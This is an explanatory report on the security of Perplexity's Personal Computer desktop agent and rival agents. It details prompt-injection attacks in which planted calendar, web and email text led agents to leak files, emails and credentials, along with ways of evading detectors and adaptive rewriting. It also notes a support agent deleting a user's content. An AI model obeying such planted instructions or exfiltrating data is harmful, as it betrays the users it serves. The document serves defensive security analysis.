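Perplexity described the agent's actions as "reversible" in April, and MacRumors repeated the word in May, when Pro subscribers gained access. Gadget Hacks' *Perplexity Personal Computer for Mac Explained* objected that Perplexity hadn't publicly explained what "reversible" covers in edge cases. Castellano's later help article doesn't explain it either, and its answer about security mentions neither an audit trail nor an undo function.

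For an agent that sends messages, the claim can't be true without exceptions. The table is based on how Macs and online services normally work.

| Action | Can the user reverse it? | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Rename or move a file | Usually | The old name or location |
| Put a file in the Trash | Yes, until someone empties the Trash | Moving it back |
| Overwrite or permanently delete a file | Only with an earlier copy | A backup or a saved version |
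| Buy something | Sometimes | The seller's agreement |
| Send an iMessage | Rarely in any useful sense | Apple allows two minutes to unsend it, but the recipient may already have read it |
| Send an email | No, once it has arrived | Some services hold outgoing mail for a few seconds |
| Submit a form to a website | Rarely | The site's agreement to delete the data |
| Disclose private information | No | The user can only limit the harm |

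How much the user can limit the harm from a leak depends on what was leaked. They can change a password in a minute and replace a bank card in a week, but they can't change their date of birth.

Undoing even simple actions depends on what the log records. When an administrator changes a setting, Perplexity's enterprise log records the old and new values. If it also recorded the old and new name of every file, a simple program could reverse 300 renames. Without that record, the agent would have to work out the old names from memory or guess. Moving files can also destroy them. If two folders each contain an "invoice.pdf" and a script moves both files into a third folder, the second can replace the first without warning.

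Recovering overwritten or deleted files requires a backup. Time Machine, Apple's built-in backup program, keeps hourly copies for the past 24 hours and daily copies for the past month. If it ran at 2:00 and the agent ruined a spreadsheet at 2:10, the user would lose at most ten minutes of work. A user who notices three days later may have to go back to a daily copy, and if the agent created a file and overwrote it between two backups, the first version is gone. An agent with Full Disk Access may also be able to reach the backups, so it's worth keeping another copy on a disk that isn't connected to the Mac.

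### Has Perplexity documented an undo mechanism?

The closest thing to an undo feature is the snapshot system in SPACE, Perplexity's cloud sandbox. Perplexity could probably use it to return a session to its state before a mistake, but it hasn't announced a button that lets users do this. A snapshot contains only the sandbox, so restoring one would bring back an earlier draft of a report but wouldn't restore a folder on the Mac or retract an email.

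This may explain why the April wording mentioned the sandbox and reversibility together. The claim of reversibility is most plausible for files that the agent creates in the sandbox and hasn't yet copied elsewhere.

*Perplexity Personal Computer* (2026), a post on Tsai's blog, quotes a user, John Gordon, who believed that Perplexity's AI support agent had mistaken his complaint for a request and removed all his content. The agent then ran an automated restore that, in his words, "doesn't actually work that well". This is one person's account of a different system, so it isn't evidence about Personal Computer's reliability, but it does show why a user should test a restore before depending on one.

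To test undo safely, a user can put ten unimportant files in a connected folder and keep copies outside any connected folder. The user can ask the agent to rename five, overwrite three and delete two, then start a new session and ask it to undo everything. Comparing the files with the copies will show which changes the agent reversed, and the user can check the side panel to see whether it had listed them.

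### Who reads the log?

Even a perfect log is useful only if someone reads it, and an always-on agent can produce a long one. At one entry a minute, the log would grow by 1,440 entries a day. Reading them at five seconds each would take two hours, which might be more time than the agent saves.

Experience with the product suggests that users have to check its work. After nine months of near-daily use, Karo gave Computer 7 out of 10 for automation and recurring work because the runs "need checking", and recommended it for research-heavy work that the user reviews before it goes out. The review mostly covers the cloud agent, where an unchecked mistake often results in a bad report, but a mistake on the Mac could leave the user with a missing folder.

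Alerts would point users to the few log entries that matter. An agent could notify the user when it emails an address for the first time, changes more than 20 files in a minute, or attaches something from outside the project folder. The user could then stop the agent while the damage was still small. Adversa AI advises organisations to send their logs to a central monitoring system and set automatic alerts for unusual connector use. Individual subscribers have no documented equivalent. Too many alerts would cause the same fatigue as approval requests, so users would want to set the thresholds.

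A daily summary suits mistakes that the user can still repair the next day, such as misfiled invoices. It should list everything the agent sent, bought, deleted or overwrote, and leave out files it only read, unless they contained something unusually private. Computer can already write scheduled morning briefings, so the user could ask for one about Computer's own work. The model would be reporting on its own actions, so the user should occasionally compare the briefing with the Sent folder and the Trash. If the summary arrives every morning, the user can still restore files from Time Machine's hourly copies.

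## Can a malicious email or web page turn the agent against its user?

A malicious email or web page can in principle turn the agent against its user, and researchers have done this to Comet, the browser that Personal Computer can operate. In an attack published in March 2026, text planted in a calendar invitation led Comet to open files on the user's computer and send their contents to an outside website. Perplexity has blocked that attack, but the underlying weakness is in the AI models. In an October 2026 study that Perplexity co-authored, an automated attacker that kept revising its text had some success against every model it targeted. There is no known published security test of Personal Computer itself.

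### Three abilities that are dangerous together

An agent can leak private data to a stranger if, in the same session, it reads text the stranger wrote, has access to the data and can send information out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the leak. For example, an agent that reads only public web pages has no private data to leak. Adversa AI's *Perplexity Agent Security Risks* uses Simon Willison's term for this combination, the "lethal trifecta".

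Personal Computer has all three abilities. It reads emails, messages and web pages that anyone can write. Adversa AI says it can access private data through local files, the 400-odd connectors and the websites where the user is already logged in. It can send information out through email, Slack or the browser, which can open any web address, according to Adversa AI.

The model can't be relied on to ignore instructions from strangers, for reasons Perplexity explained in a submission to the US standards agency NIST, dated two days before the company announced Personal Computer. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an application labels each piece of text as coming from the developer, the user or some other source. The model then receives everything as one long sequence. Training teaches it to give some labels more authority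 than others, but nothing in its architecture forces it to.

Splitting the work among several models doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues warn that an attacker can manipulate one agent into giving orders to another with more access. In the search for a cheaper phone plan, the sub-agent that reads the comparison sites may have no access to the Mac. But it reports to the managing model, which does have access, and the report could include an instruction planted on one of those sites.

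### What did researchers find in Comet in 2025?

Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack Comet before its release. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes five working attacks that the auditors built in April 2025. In each attack, the user asked for a summary of a web page, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. The pages tricked the assistant with methods such as fake security checks and fake messages from the user.

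One attack worked when its text contained typing errors, but when the auditors corrected them, the assistant recognised the message as fraudulent. A defence that depends on such details is hard to trust, because nobody can test every possible wording.

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, credited the audit with helping to close these gaps before launch. But in August 2025, about a month after the launch, the browser company Brave disclosed a very similar weakness. According to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), text invisible to the user could make the assistant fetch a one-time password from the user's email. Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025) reported a similar attack from later that year, in which the security company LayerX showed that a crafted link could exploit connected email and calendars.

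Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* recommended that a browser always ask the user right before sending an email. According to Evoke Security (2025), by December Comet's confirmation rules also covered emails and calendar changes, and the browser notified the user when it detected something suspicious. Both measures reduce the harm from a successful attack, but neither makes the model better at distinguishing instructions from data.

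### How did a calendar invitation steal local files?

The security company Zenity disclosed a set of attacks called PleaseFix on 3 March 2026, eight days before Perplexity announced Personal Computer. Zenity tested the attacks on Comet. An attacker sent the victim an ordinary-looking meeting invitation with extra text further down, where few people would scroll. When the victim asked Comet to accept the meeting, the text directed the agent to a website with more instructions. The agent then searched the computer's folders, opened a file of dummy passwords and sent its contents to the attacker's site.

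The user had only asked Comet to accept the meeting and had no reason to look further. In one version of the attack, Comet showed a warning after the data had already been sent, and in another, which ran in the background, it showed no warning.

The fix took almost four months, according to the timeline in Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | Zenity reports the attack to Perplexity |
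| 21 November 2025 | The bug-reporting platform Bugcrowd raises the severity to P1, its highest level |
| 4 December 2025 | Perplexity acknowledges the flaw and says it is working on a fix |
| 23 January 2026 | Perplexity issues a fix |
| 27 January 2026 | Zenity reports a way around it |
| 11 February 2026 | Perplexity issues a second fix |
| 13 February 2026 | Zenity confirms that the second fix works |

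According to Zenity, Perplexity reproduced the attack and classified it as critical. It then changed Comet's code so that the agent can't open local files through the browser's address bar, regardless of the model's output, though the user still can. Perplexity also made the agent ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions. Zenity rightly considered the block in the code much stronger than the added confirmations, since planted text can't override a restriction enforced by ordinary code.

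But the block probably does little to protect Personal Computer. It stops the agent from reaching the disk through the browser, but Personal Computer also lets the agent open files through the Mac app. That access is the point of the product, so Perplexity can't simply remove it. A misleading invitation might still lead the agent to a file in a connected folder, though this is an inference that Zenity didn't test.

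PleaseFix also included an attack on password managers. Zenity (2026) reported that planted text could make Comet misuse its access to 1Password to steal individual passwords or take over the whole account. 1Password attributed the underlying problem to Comet, and Perplexity fixed it before the disclosure. Personal Computer's arrangement with 1Password hides passwords from the AI model, but that might not prevent this kind of attack if the agent can operate the password manager.

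### How many attacks does BrowseSafe catch?

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes Perplexity's detector for planted instructions, also called BrowseSafe. Perplexity marks every tool that can return text from outside, including tools that fetch web pages, emails, calendar events and uploaded files. When the agent uses one of these tools, BrowseSafe splits the returned text into pieces and checks each one while the agent plans its next step. If any piece looks malicious, the system withholds the whole text and gives the agent a short notice instead, so the agent can change course and tell the user.

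The researchers trained the detector, a language model, on 11,039 web pages and tested it on another 3,680. About half the pages contained an attack, and many of the others contained harmless elements that resembled one.

| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 84.1% | It caught about 84 of every 100 attacks and missed 16 |
| Precision | 97.8% | About 98 of every 100 alarms were correct |
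| F1 score | 0.904 | A combination of the two, where 1 would be perfect |

The researchers set the detector's threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1%, although the published scores imply a rate closer to 1.7%. They could have caught more attacks by accepting more false alarms. When they tested the detector on attacks hidden in places left out of its training, its F1 score fell to 0.788. An attacker who finds a new place to hide text is therefore more likely to evade it.

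Precision also looks much worse outside the laboratory, where attacks are rare. Suppose the agent reads 10,000 pages and 10 of them contain an attack. At the rates above, BrowseSafe would catch about eight attacks and also flag about 170 harmless pages:

share of alarms that are real = 8 ÷ (8 + 170) ≈ 4%

Perplexity's own data suggests that most flagged pages are false alarms. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study of about 603,000 pages that a classifier in a working browser agent, presumably Comet, had flagged. The researchers added other suspicious pages and had three AI models judge them all. By majority vote, the models found a real attack in only 58,036 pages, so at most about one flagged page in nine was malicious. False alarms matter too, because the agent can't answer a genuine email from the user's landlord if the system withholds it.

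In an outside test, Lasso Security found a higher miss rate, getting 36% of its attacks past BrowseSafe with fairly standard methods such as encoding the text. TechTalks' *Vulnerability in Perplexity’s BrowseSafe shows why single models can’t stop prompt injection* (2026) explains that Lasso ran the downloadable model by itself. The result is therefore a fair measure of BrowseSafe but not of Comet, whose other defences might have caught some of the attacks that the detector missed.

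The original BrowseSafe also reads only text, so it can't check for instructions inside images, which an agent that works from screenshots could encounter. Chen and colleagues trained two much smaller replacements, one for text and one for screenshots. Judging by their published scores, the text detector misses about 2% of attacks when it reads a page's HTML, and 6% to 8% in two simplified text formats. The screenshot detector misses about 7%. The test pages came from the same collection as the training pages, so both detectors could miss a larger share of new types of attack.

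The paper doesn't establish whether Perplexity uses the new detectors in its products. They are small enough to run on a Mac, which would suit the local-first mode. It is also unclear whether any detector checks text that the agent reads in Mac apps such as Messages.

### Do the latest models resist these attacks?

Chen and colleagues also tested attacks that adapt. They gave seven AI models 1,024 tasks in a simulated environment, with a planted instruction in each. If the attack failed, other models used the agent's response to rewrite the instruction and tried again, up to 64 times. The table gives the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded.

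| Model | Original text | After rewriting | After rewriting, if the attack had to change something in an app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

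The first column of results shows that these models resisted at least 96% of attacks copied from real websites, but they resisted far fewer once the attacks were rewritten. An attacker can rewrite and test an attack in private by subscribing to the same agent. Zenity prepared its calendar attack this way, using one Google account for the attacker and one for the victim. Once the text works reliably, a single email to the real target may be enough.

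The last column is more encouraging, at least for Sonnet 5, which was much harder to manipulate into changing something than into giving a wrong answer. Still, 7.9% is a high failure rate for an agent with access to someone's email and bank statements.

These results are for the models without BrowseSafe or approval requests, so a complete product should do better. The rewriting test also left out the strongest models in the study, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may be more resistant. But Personal Computer divides its work among many models, and if a weaker one reads the malicious page, a strong managing model may not help much.

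A model can recognise an attack and still obey it. Across 15 models in the study, in 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model identified the page as an attack when asked about it separately. Sonnet 5 both recognised the attack and followed the instruction on about 20% of pages. This figure is higher than the 2.1% in the table because following an instruction is a looser standard than achieving the attacker's whole goal. These results are a good argument for a separate detector that can withhold the page from the model doing the task.

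### Does the bug bounty get flaws fixed?

Perplexity runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, and uses the findings to update BrowseSafe. The company's speed in fixing reported flaws has varied. When the security firm Hacktron reported a conventional flaw in Comet in 2025, Perplexity fixed it within 24 hours and paid $6,000, according to Adversa AI. Zenity's report took 114 days from submission to a confirmed fix.

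Perplexity apparently made no fix in response to a report from LayerX. LayerX got six AI browsers and assistants, including Comet, to treat their task as a game in which normal rules didn't apply. All six then copied login details from a private code repository and handed them over. LayerX reported the attack to Perplexity on 20 October 2025, two days before Zenity's report, and lists the outcome as "Closed / ignored". It lists OpenAI's browser as fixed and Anthropic's patch as failed. The findings became public in mid-2026; the OECD's *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026) is dated 30 June.

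This account comes from LayerX, and Perplexity may have since changed Comet for other reasons. But LayerX's advice applies directly to Personal Computer. LayerX recommends that agents ask before they read anything in a logged-in account, whereas Personal Computer's documented approval requests come later, when the agent sends, buys or deletes something.

### What has been tested, and what hasn't?

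All the attacks described so far targeted Comet, BrowseSafe or the underlying models. Adversa AI says Trail of Bits also reviewed Perplexity's cloud sandbox, but the published audit covers only the browser. No known test covers Personal Computer's work in Mail, Messages or Finder, or tasks that start with an incoming email.

The findings still matter because Personal Computer can operate Comet and relies on models with the same weakness. But they don't show how often an attack on Personal Computer would succeed, because Perplexity has fixed several of the flaws, the models have changed, and the Mac app may have defences that nobody outside the company has described. A useful test would run the agent on a Mac full of dummy files, send it realistic emails containing planted requests, let the attacker revise the text, and count how many files the agent leaked.

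### One email, followed through every control

Suppose a user has asked Personal Computer to deal with routine email as it arrives, using the original version that runs in the cloud. At 2:10 in the morning an email comes in that seems to be from the landlord's letting agency. It explains that the yearly tenant check is due and asks for the details of the latest bank statement in an online form. A thief wrote the email and owns the website. The agent needs only a few steps:

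1. Read the email.
2. Find and open the bank statement.
3. Open the form in Comet.
4. Copy in the details and submit them.

BrowseSafe is the first defence, and it might flag the email as an attack before the request reaches the agent. But the email contains no hidden text or strange commands, and real letting agencies do ask for bank statements. In the original BrowseSafe tests, more than 20 models averaged 85% accuracy on attacks with explicit commands and 75% on attacks written to blend in with normal text. Here, the detector would also need information about whether this user has a letting agency and what its real address is.

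**Folder limits** keep the agent from finding and sending the statement if the file is outside the connected folders and the agent searches only with its own file tools. They fail if the user has connected the whole Documents folder, which would be natural for someone who wants help with paperwork. They may also fail if the agent uses Finder or finds a copy in Gmail.

**Approval** would work well if the thief had asked for a reply by email, because the agent would have to wait for the user to wake up and approve it. Filling in a web form isn't on any documented list of actions that need approval, so a thief who knows the product would choose a form. Perplexity's stricter confirmation rules after PleaseFix might cover web forms, but no list of the affected actions is available. Even if the agent asked for approval, a tired user might approve a form for the "letting agency" without checking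 the web address.

**The kill switch** might help if the user is at the Mac, sees the form being filled in and stops the agent before step 4. Nobody is likely to be watching at 2:10 a.m., but the switch could still help later that morning if the thief has sent a second email asking for a passport scan.

**The log** could limit the damage from the theft, though it can't prevent it. If the log shows which statement the agent opened and where it sent the details, the user can warn the bank the same morning. Perplexity hasn't documented a record of form submissions for individual subscribers, but Comet's history should at least contain the form's address.

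Other controls have even less effect here. Two-factor authentication doesn't apply, because nobody started the task from an iPhone. The cloud sandbox doesn't help either, because it confines code and this theft uses the browser. In hybrid compute, the Privacy Gate might help if it happened to mask the account number before a cloud model filled in the form. The local-first mode offers the best protection of any version, because the agent has to ask before it goes online. The email would then wait until the user could review it properly in the morning.

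### What would stop the attack more reliably?

Li and colleagues argue that every agent needs at least one layer of ordinary code that blocks forbidden actions whatever the model outputs. Here, that code could prevent the agent from entering data from a private file on a website the user hasn't approved. This would stop the theft even if BrowseSafe missed the email and the model followed its instructions. It would also prevent the agent from filling in some legitimate forms until the user approved the site.

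They also describe a more ambitious design called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan, while another reads the untrusted text but can't change the plan. If the user asked for a summary of new emails, the plan would contain no step for filling in forms, so the agent wouldn't carry out the thief's request.

This design is hard to apply to an always-on assistant. When the user's instruction is to deal with whatever arrives, the emails themselves determine what needs doing, so a plan written beforehand has to allow for tasks that aren't yet known. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to specify every legitimate plan for such open-ended agents. Perplexity hasn't documented a design of this kind for Personal Computer.

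Users can get some of the same protection by splitting up work so that no task combines all three abilities. The agent could sort incoming email without access to private folders or the browser. It could research phone plans in a Comet profile that isn't logged in to anything, with the Gmail connector switched off. The user would give the agent access to the bank statement only for tasks that involve no outside text. This takes discipline, particularly because Personal Computer has no documented setting that changes the agent's access from one task to the next.

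## Is it safer than OpenClaw and other desktop agents?

Personal Computer is probably safer than OpenClaw if both run with their default settings. OpenClaw runs commands on the user's own machine without asking, while Perplexity runs most code in its cloud and promises to ask before sensitive actions. There is no good evidence that Personal Computer is safer than Anthropic's Claude Cowork or OpenAI's Codex, which also work with a Mac's files and apps. Anthropic and OpenAI document their controls in more detail than Perplexity does. No known test compares the four on the same tasks.

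### What is Perplexity's case?

OpenClaw is the open-source agent that Summer Yue and many others ran on their Mac minis. Once it became popular, several companies offered versions they described as safer. Besides Perplexity, The Information named Nvidia, which was working on a platform called NemoClaw, and Genspark, which gives each user a virtual computer in the cloud.

When Srinivas compared local agents to malware in February 2026, Perplexity had only its cloud agent. He also told Goldman that Perplexity's engineers had taken a long time to set up OpenClaw. That is partly a safety argument, because a beginner who has to choose dozens of settings will probably get some wrong.

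Perplexity's argument had to change in March, when Personal Computer gave the same cloud agent access to the Mac. The company now claimed to be more secure than OpenClaw because the user had to confirm every sensitive action, according to Neowin. OODA Loop's *Perplexity pitches a more secure OpenClaw* reported that the user had to confirm all actions. That can't be literally true, because an agent that asked before every action would be useless for overnight work. By May, iClarified's *Perplexity Expands 'Personal Computer' AI Agent App to All Mac Users* (2026) described approvals that appear "when needed".

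Perplexity still promoted its use of the cloud. MacRumors reported that the company combined local and server environments "for security and productivity". But in the company text reproduced in MacTech's *Personal Computer now available to all users on macOS* (2026), Perplexity said it ran heavier tasks in the cloud sandbox to save the Mac's computing resources.

### How much does the cloud help?

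Suppose a user asks an agent to remove duplicate photos, and the AI model writes a buggy script that deletes every photo it finds. With OpenClaw's defaults, the script runs on the Mac and deletes the originals. If Personal Computer runs the script on copies in SPACE, the originals survive. This advantage answers part of Srinivas's objection to local agents.

It doesn't resolve the rest, because the agent must eventually delete the duplicates on the Mac itself. The photos' safety then depends on the approval request, just as it would if the agent ran locally and asked first.

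OpenClaw is better for privacy in some ways. It stores its session records and account credentials on the user's machine, and the user can run the AI model there too. Anyone who breaks into the machine may get the records and credentials, but the original Personal Computer sends what it reads to Perplexity's servers and stores connector tokens there. Personal Computer's local-first mode removes much of that exposure. However, the agent then runs on the Mac, like the agents Srinivas criticised, so it can no longer be considered safer because it runs in the cloud.

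Adversa AI's security ratings follow the same pattern. The company gave the cloud-based Computer a 9 for its defences, but only a 4 to Perplexity's wider assistant, which includes Comet and Personal Computer. It identified the wider assistant's main risk as the combination of outside content and logged-in browser sessions. Adversa AI's profiles contain inconsistencies, so the exact scores deserve little weight. But the reasoning is sound, because the agent becomes riskier as it gains access to more of the user's accounts.

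### How risky is OpenClaw?

OpenClaw warns users on its security page (May 2026 copy) that no set-up is perfectly secure and that they should assume the model can be manipulated. By default, the agent can run commands on the user's machine without an approval prompt, which OpenClaw describes as a deliberate choice for a personal assistant. The sandbox is optional. With these defaults, a typed instruction to ask first was probably all that protected Summer Yue's inbox.

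Version 2.0, from August 2026, kept the permissive approach. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of a report in The Register, reports that the new sandbox for untrusted code is off by default and that the store for passwords and keys doesn't encrypt them on disk. According to OpenClaw's notes, an August release added a permission mode for each session, but existing sessions keep their old settings until someone chooses a mode. A user who installed the update and changed nothing may therefore be no safer.

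OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, bring another risk. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* that criminals had published harmful skills, including two that stole data from Macs. Srinivas's comparison with malware was literally true of those skills, though not of OpenClaw itself.

ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises an October experiment on a Mac mini in which the agent, running with default settings, read, changed and deleted files outside its workspace, the folder it was supposed to use. It refused one request to create a file outside that folder. One person ran the test with a very small AI model, and OpenClaw's own security check had warned beforehand that the sandbox was off. But the result is what one would expect from the documentation.

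OpenClaw has one advantage over Personal Computer in that outsiders have examined the product itself. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical, and OpenClaw's developers fixed every one they could act on. One lesson was that when a user revokes an agent's access, the change must also apply to tasks that are already running. Perplexity's users would want to know whether Personal Computer's kill switch and settings work that way.

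A careful user can also make OpenClaw much stricter. OpenClaw publishes a starting configuration that blocks commands, file access and automation, and the user can then allow individual tools. It also suggests having an agent without tools read untrusted text and pass a summary to the main agent. Someone who does all this may have a safer agent than Personal Computer, though a less capable one. Most people keep the defaults, so the defaults matter more for a comparison.

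### How do the defaults compare?

Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which can also operate other Mac apps. The table gives the date of the documentation or report behind each entry. OpenAI may have changed Codex since June, which is also the date of Perplexity's help article.

| | Personal Computer | OpenClaw | Claude Cowork | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
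| File scope | Connected folders, to read and write (June 2026) | Commands can reach whatever the user's account can; a workspace limit is optional (May 2026) | Connected folders, except through app control (November 2026) | Writes only in the current workspace unless the user approves more (June 2026) |
| App control | Mail, Finder, Messages and others; no permission for each app documented (June 2026) | Through commands, with no OpenClaw prompt (May 2026) | Off until the user enables it, then asks for each app (November 2026) | Needs a plugin, then asks for each app; terminal apps excluded (June 2026) |
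| Approvals | Before sending, posting, buying or deleting (May 2026) | None for commands (May 2026) | Automatic review is becoming the default on most plans; the agent asks before permanent deletion, except through app control (November 2026) | Before writing outside the workspace or using the network (June 2026) |
| Where code runs | Perplexity's cloud (June 2026); the Mac in local-first mode (October 2026) | The user's machine, without a sandbox (May 2026) | Anthropic's cloud (November 2026) | The user's machine, in a sandbox, or OpenAI's cloud (June 2026) |
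| Logs | Full audit trail promised (March 2026); not in the help article (June 2026) | Session records on disk (May 2026), now in a database (August 2026) | Task history; Team and Enterprise can export events (November 2026) | Detailed export available but off (June 2026) |
| Stopping | Kill switch promised (March 2026); remote pause documented (June 2026) | Typed stop command (2026) | The user can stop a task at any point; scheduled tasks need pausing or deleting (November 2026) | The user can stop a task or take over at any time (June 2026) |

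The Personal Computer entries come mainly from Castellano's help article, but the list of approvals comes from Adversa AI. Pogorelec (2026) reported that OpenClaw 2.0 moves sessions into a database, in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*.

Running tasks in the cloud no longer sets Perplexity apart. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains that new tasks on its individual plans have run in the cloud since 6 October, with the desktop app providing access to the user's files, browser and apps. This setup is very close to that of the original Personal Computer.

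Anthropic also says that the folder limit doesn't apply to app control. The agent can use an app the user has approved to open, change or delete files in other folders, and it doesn't ask before deleting them as it usually would. Personal Computer probably has the same gap through Finder, but Perplexity hasn't documented whether it does. Cowork at least asks before it uses each app, and it blocks some investment and cryptocurrency apps by default, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*. Users can also block other apps.

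MacStories' April article *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* grouped Personal Computer with Claude's app control because both relied on screen recording and AppleScript. Codex instead reads the structure that apps provide for screen readers. The article's description of Personal Computer is the best available hint that Perplexity's app needs the Screen Recording and Automation permissions as well as Accessibility.

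Codex has the strongest documented limit on changes to files. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs commands in a sandbox that macOS itself enforces. A faulty script that tried to delete photos outside the workspace would fail, even if the model's instructions were no longer in its context. Network access is also off by default, so the script couldn't upload the photos.

Codex, like its rivals, can get around some of these limits by operating other apps. But OpenAI's *Computer Use* says Codex can't operate terminal apps, because that could let it bypass its own security rules. Codex also can't approve macOS security prompts. Perplexity documents no such exclusion for Personal Computer.

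OpenAI's *Codex app settings* describes another useful rule: Codex asks before it uses a website, unless the user has already allowed that site. With the fake letting agency, Codex would ask before opening the thief's form. The user might still approve it, but would have a chance to refuse, and Perplexity doesn't document a similar check.

These controls don't make Codex suitable for every unattended task. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reported that users can send it tasks from a phone and have it operate approved apps behind a locked screen. If a user has chosen "Always allow" for Mail, Codex then has much the same opportunity to send a wrong email as Personal Computer does on a Mac mini.

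### What would finer control look like?

Delegate, a desktop agent from the automation company UiPath, offers a simple choice of three modes, and UiPath's *Local security configuration* (copy from 17 November 2026) explains what each one does. In Cautious mode, Delegate asks before every operation. In Adaptive mode, which UiPath recommends, it runs safe tools automatically, asks before high-impact operations, and protects credentials and sensitive files. In Full access mode, it never asks.

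The mode only sets the defaults. The user can then choose Allow, Ask or Block for each tool and connector, and can mark individual apps and websites as trusted or blocked. The agent also needs approval to access files on a protected list, whereas Personal Computer apparently has no such check on reading files.

Delegate's approval prompt also shows the agent's steps above the exact command, so the user can see the reason for the command. The user can press Escape to interrupt the agent. Perplexity could borrow both ideas.

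The design has weaknesses of its own. The setting that restricts Delegate to chosen folders is off by default, and anyone tired of questions can switch to Full access. Users can also make more mistakes when there are more settings, which was part of Srinivas's complaint about OpenClaw, but a good default with optional detailed settings is still better than no choice.

### How does an agent turn a user's wishes into rules?

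Michael and Roesner offer a way to compare these designs without relying on the makers' descriptions. They divide a permission system into three stages, in which the user specifies a rule, the system converts it into an internal version, and the system enforces that version while the agent works. A failure at any stage can defeat the rule.

Suppose the user wants the agent to ask before anything from the tax folder leaves the Mac. The user might type this instruction as a sentence, pick an option from a menu or write a structured rule. A menu is easiest, but it may have no option for a single folder.

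Next the system turns the user's instruction into a rule it can apply. If an AI model translates a written instruction, it might protect the folder called Tax but miss a tax return saved in Downloads. If the user picked the folder directly, the system can apply that choice exactly, but the return in Downloads is still unprotected.

Finally, the system enforces the rule, through ordinary code, a second AI model or a prompt that the user answers each time.

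Of the 21 systems in the survey, 11 define rules formally, and 12 enforce them predictably, either in code or by asking the user. Only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, a serious omission in the others because someone might keep an assistant for years. Only one, GAAP, tries to protect users from the agent's own provider, which matters for any cloud agent because the provider receives whatever the agent reads.

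The five commercial agents did better at letting users change their minds, but Michael and Roesner found that they tended towards the extremes of asking often or leaving decisions to an AI reviewer that the user could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that a permission covered, and users couldn't approve any in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely.

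Codex was more transparent, since its AI reviewer had a clear switch and was off by default. But the switch applied to every tool in a session, so a user couldn't let the reviewer handle file edits and still approve emails personally. In Cowork, the researchers found no way within the app to withdraw a folder permission from an old session, and reopening the session restored the permission.

These results are from May and June 2026, before Cowork moved to the cloud, and some no longer apply. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, in a copy from 24 November, describes an "Always ask" setting for individual connector tools, such as one that sends email, which is reaching users gradually. Anthropic also now discloses that tools marked "Needs approval" can run without asking in Auto mode, which it is making the default on most plans. A model checks these actions first, which spares users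 many prompts, but Anthropic warns that it can miss risky ones.

Perplexity's agent was not in the study, and its documentation allows only a partial placement:

- Specifying: the user can choose folders and connectors. For actions, Perplexity decides which ones need approval, and individual subscribers have no documented way to add to the list.
- Deriving: Perplexity's app presumably uses the chosen folders exactly as given. There is no personal rule about actions to translate.
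- Enforcing: the user answers a prompt, but it is unclear whether ordinary code or an AI model decides when the prompt appears.

This makes Personal Computer more like the agents that ask for approval than those that review actions automatically, but it gives users less choice than most of its rivals about when it asks. It may also have an automatic reviewer that Perplexity hasn't described. Michael and Roesner discovered Claude's unannounced approvals only by using the product and reading its browser log. Their method needs no inside access, so another researcher could apply it to Personal Computer by granting a few permissions, trying the same task under every setting, then revoking the permissions and trying again.

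### Which differences are established?

Personal Computer's best-supported advantage over OpenClaw is that it runs code in a sandbox by default, while OpenClaw runs commands on the user's machine, according to its documentation. Anyone can now examine the sandbox's code. Personal Computer is plausibly also easier to set up, since OpenClaw's security page alone describes dozens of settings, but nobody appears to have measured whether Perplexity's users make fewer mistakes.

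Personal Computer likely has an advantage in approvals, but this is less certain because it depends on Perplexity's own list of actions, which no outsider is known to have tested.

The evidence for Personal Computer's kill switch and audit trail comes from Perplexity's marketing. OpenClaw's documentation describes its stop command and where it keeps session records, and users can inspect the code for both. Perplexity claimed that its product was safer on these two points, but there is more published evidence for OpenClaw's versions.

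Perplexity has no established safety advantage over Cowork or Codex among the controls in the table. For work on sensitive files, Codex's file limits and Cowork's per-app permissions are better documented than Perplexity's controls. Perplexity's strongest distinct feature is its local-first mode, because Cowork sends any local file it opens to Anthropic's servers for processing. That mode is a privacy advantage, but it doesn't make the agent less likely to delete the wrong folder.
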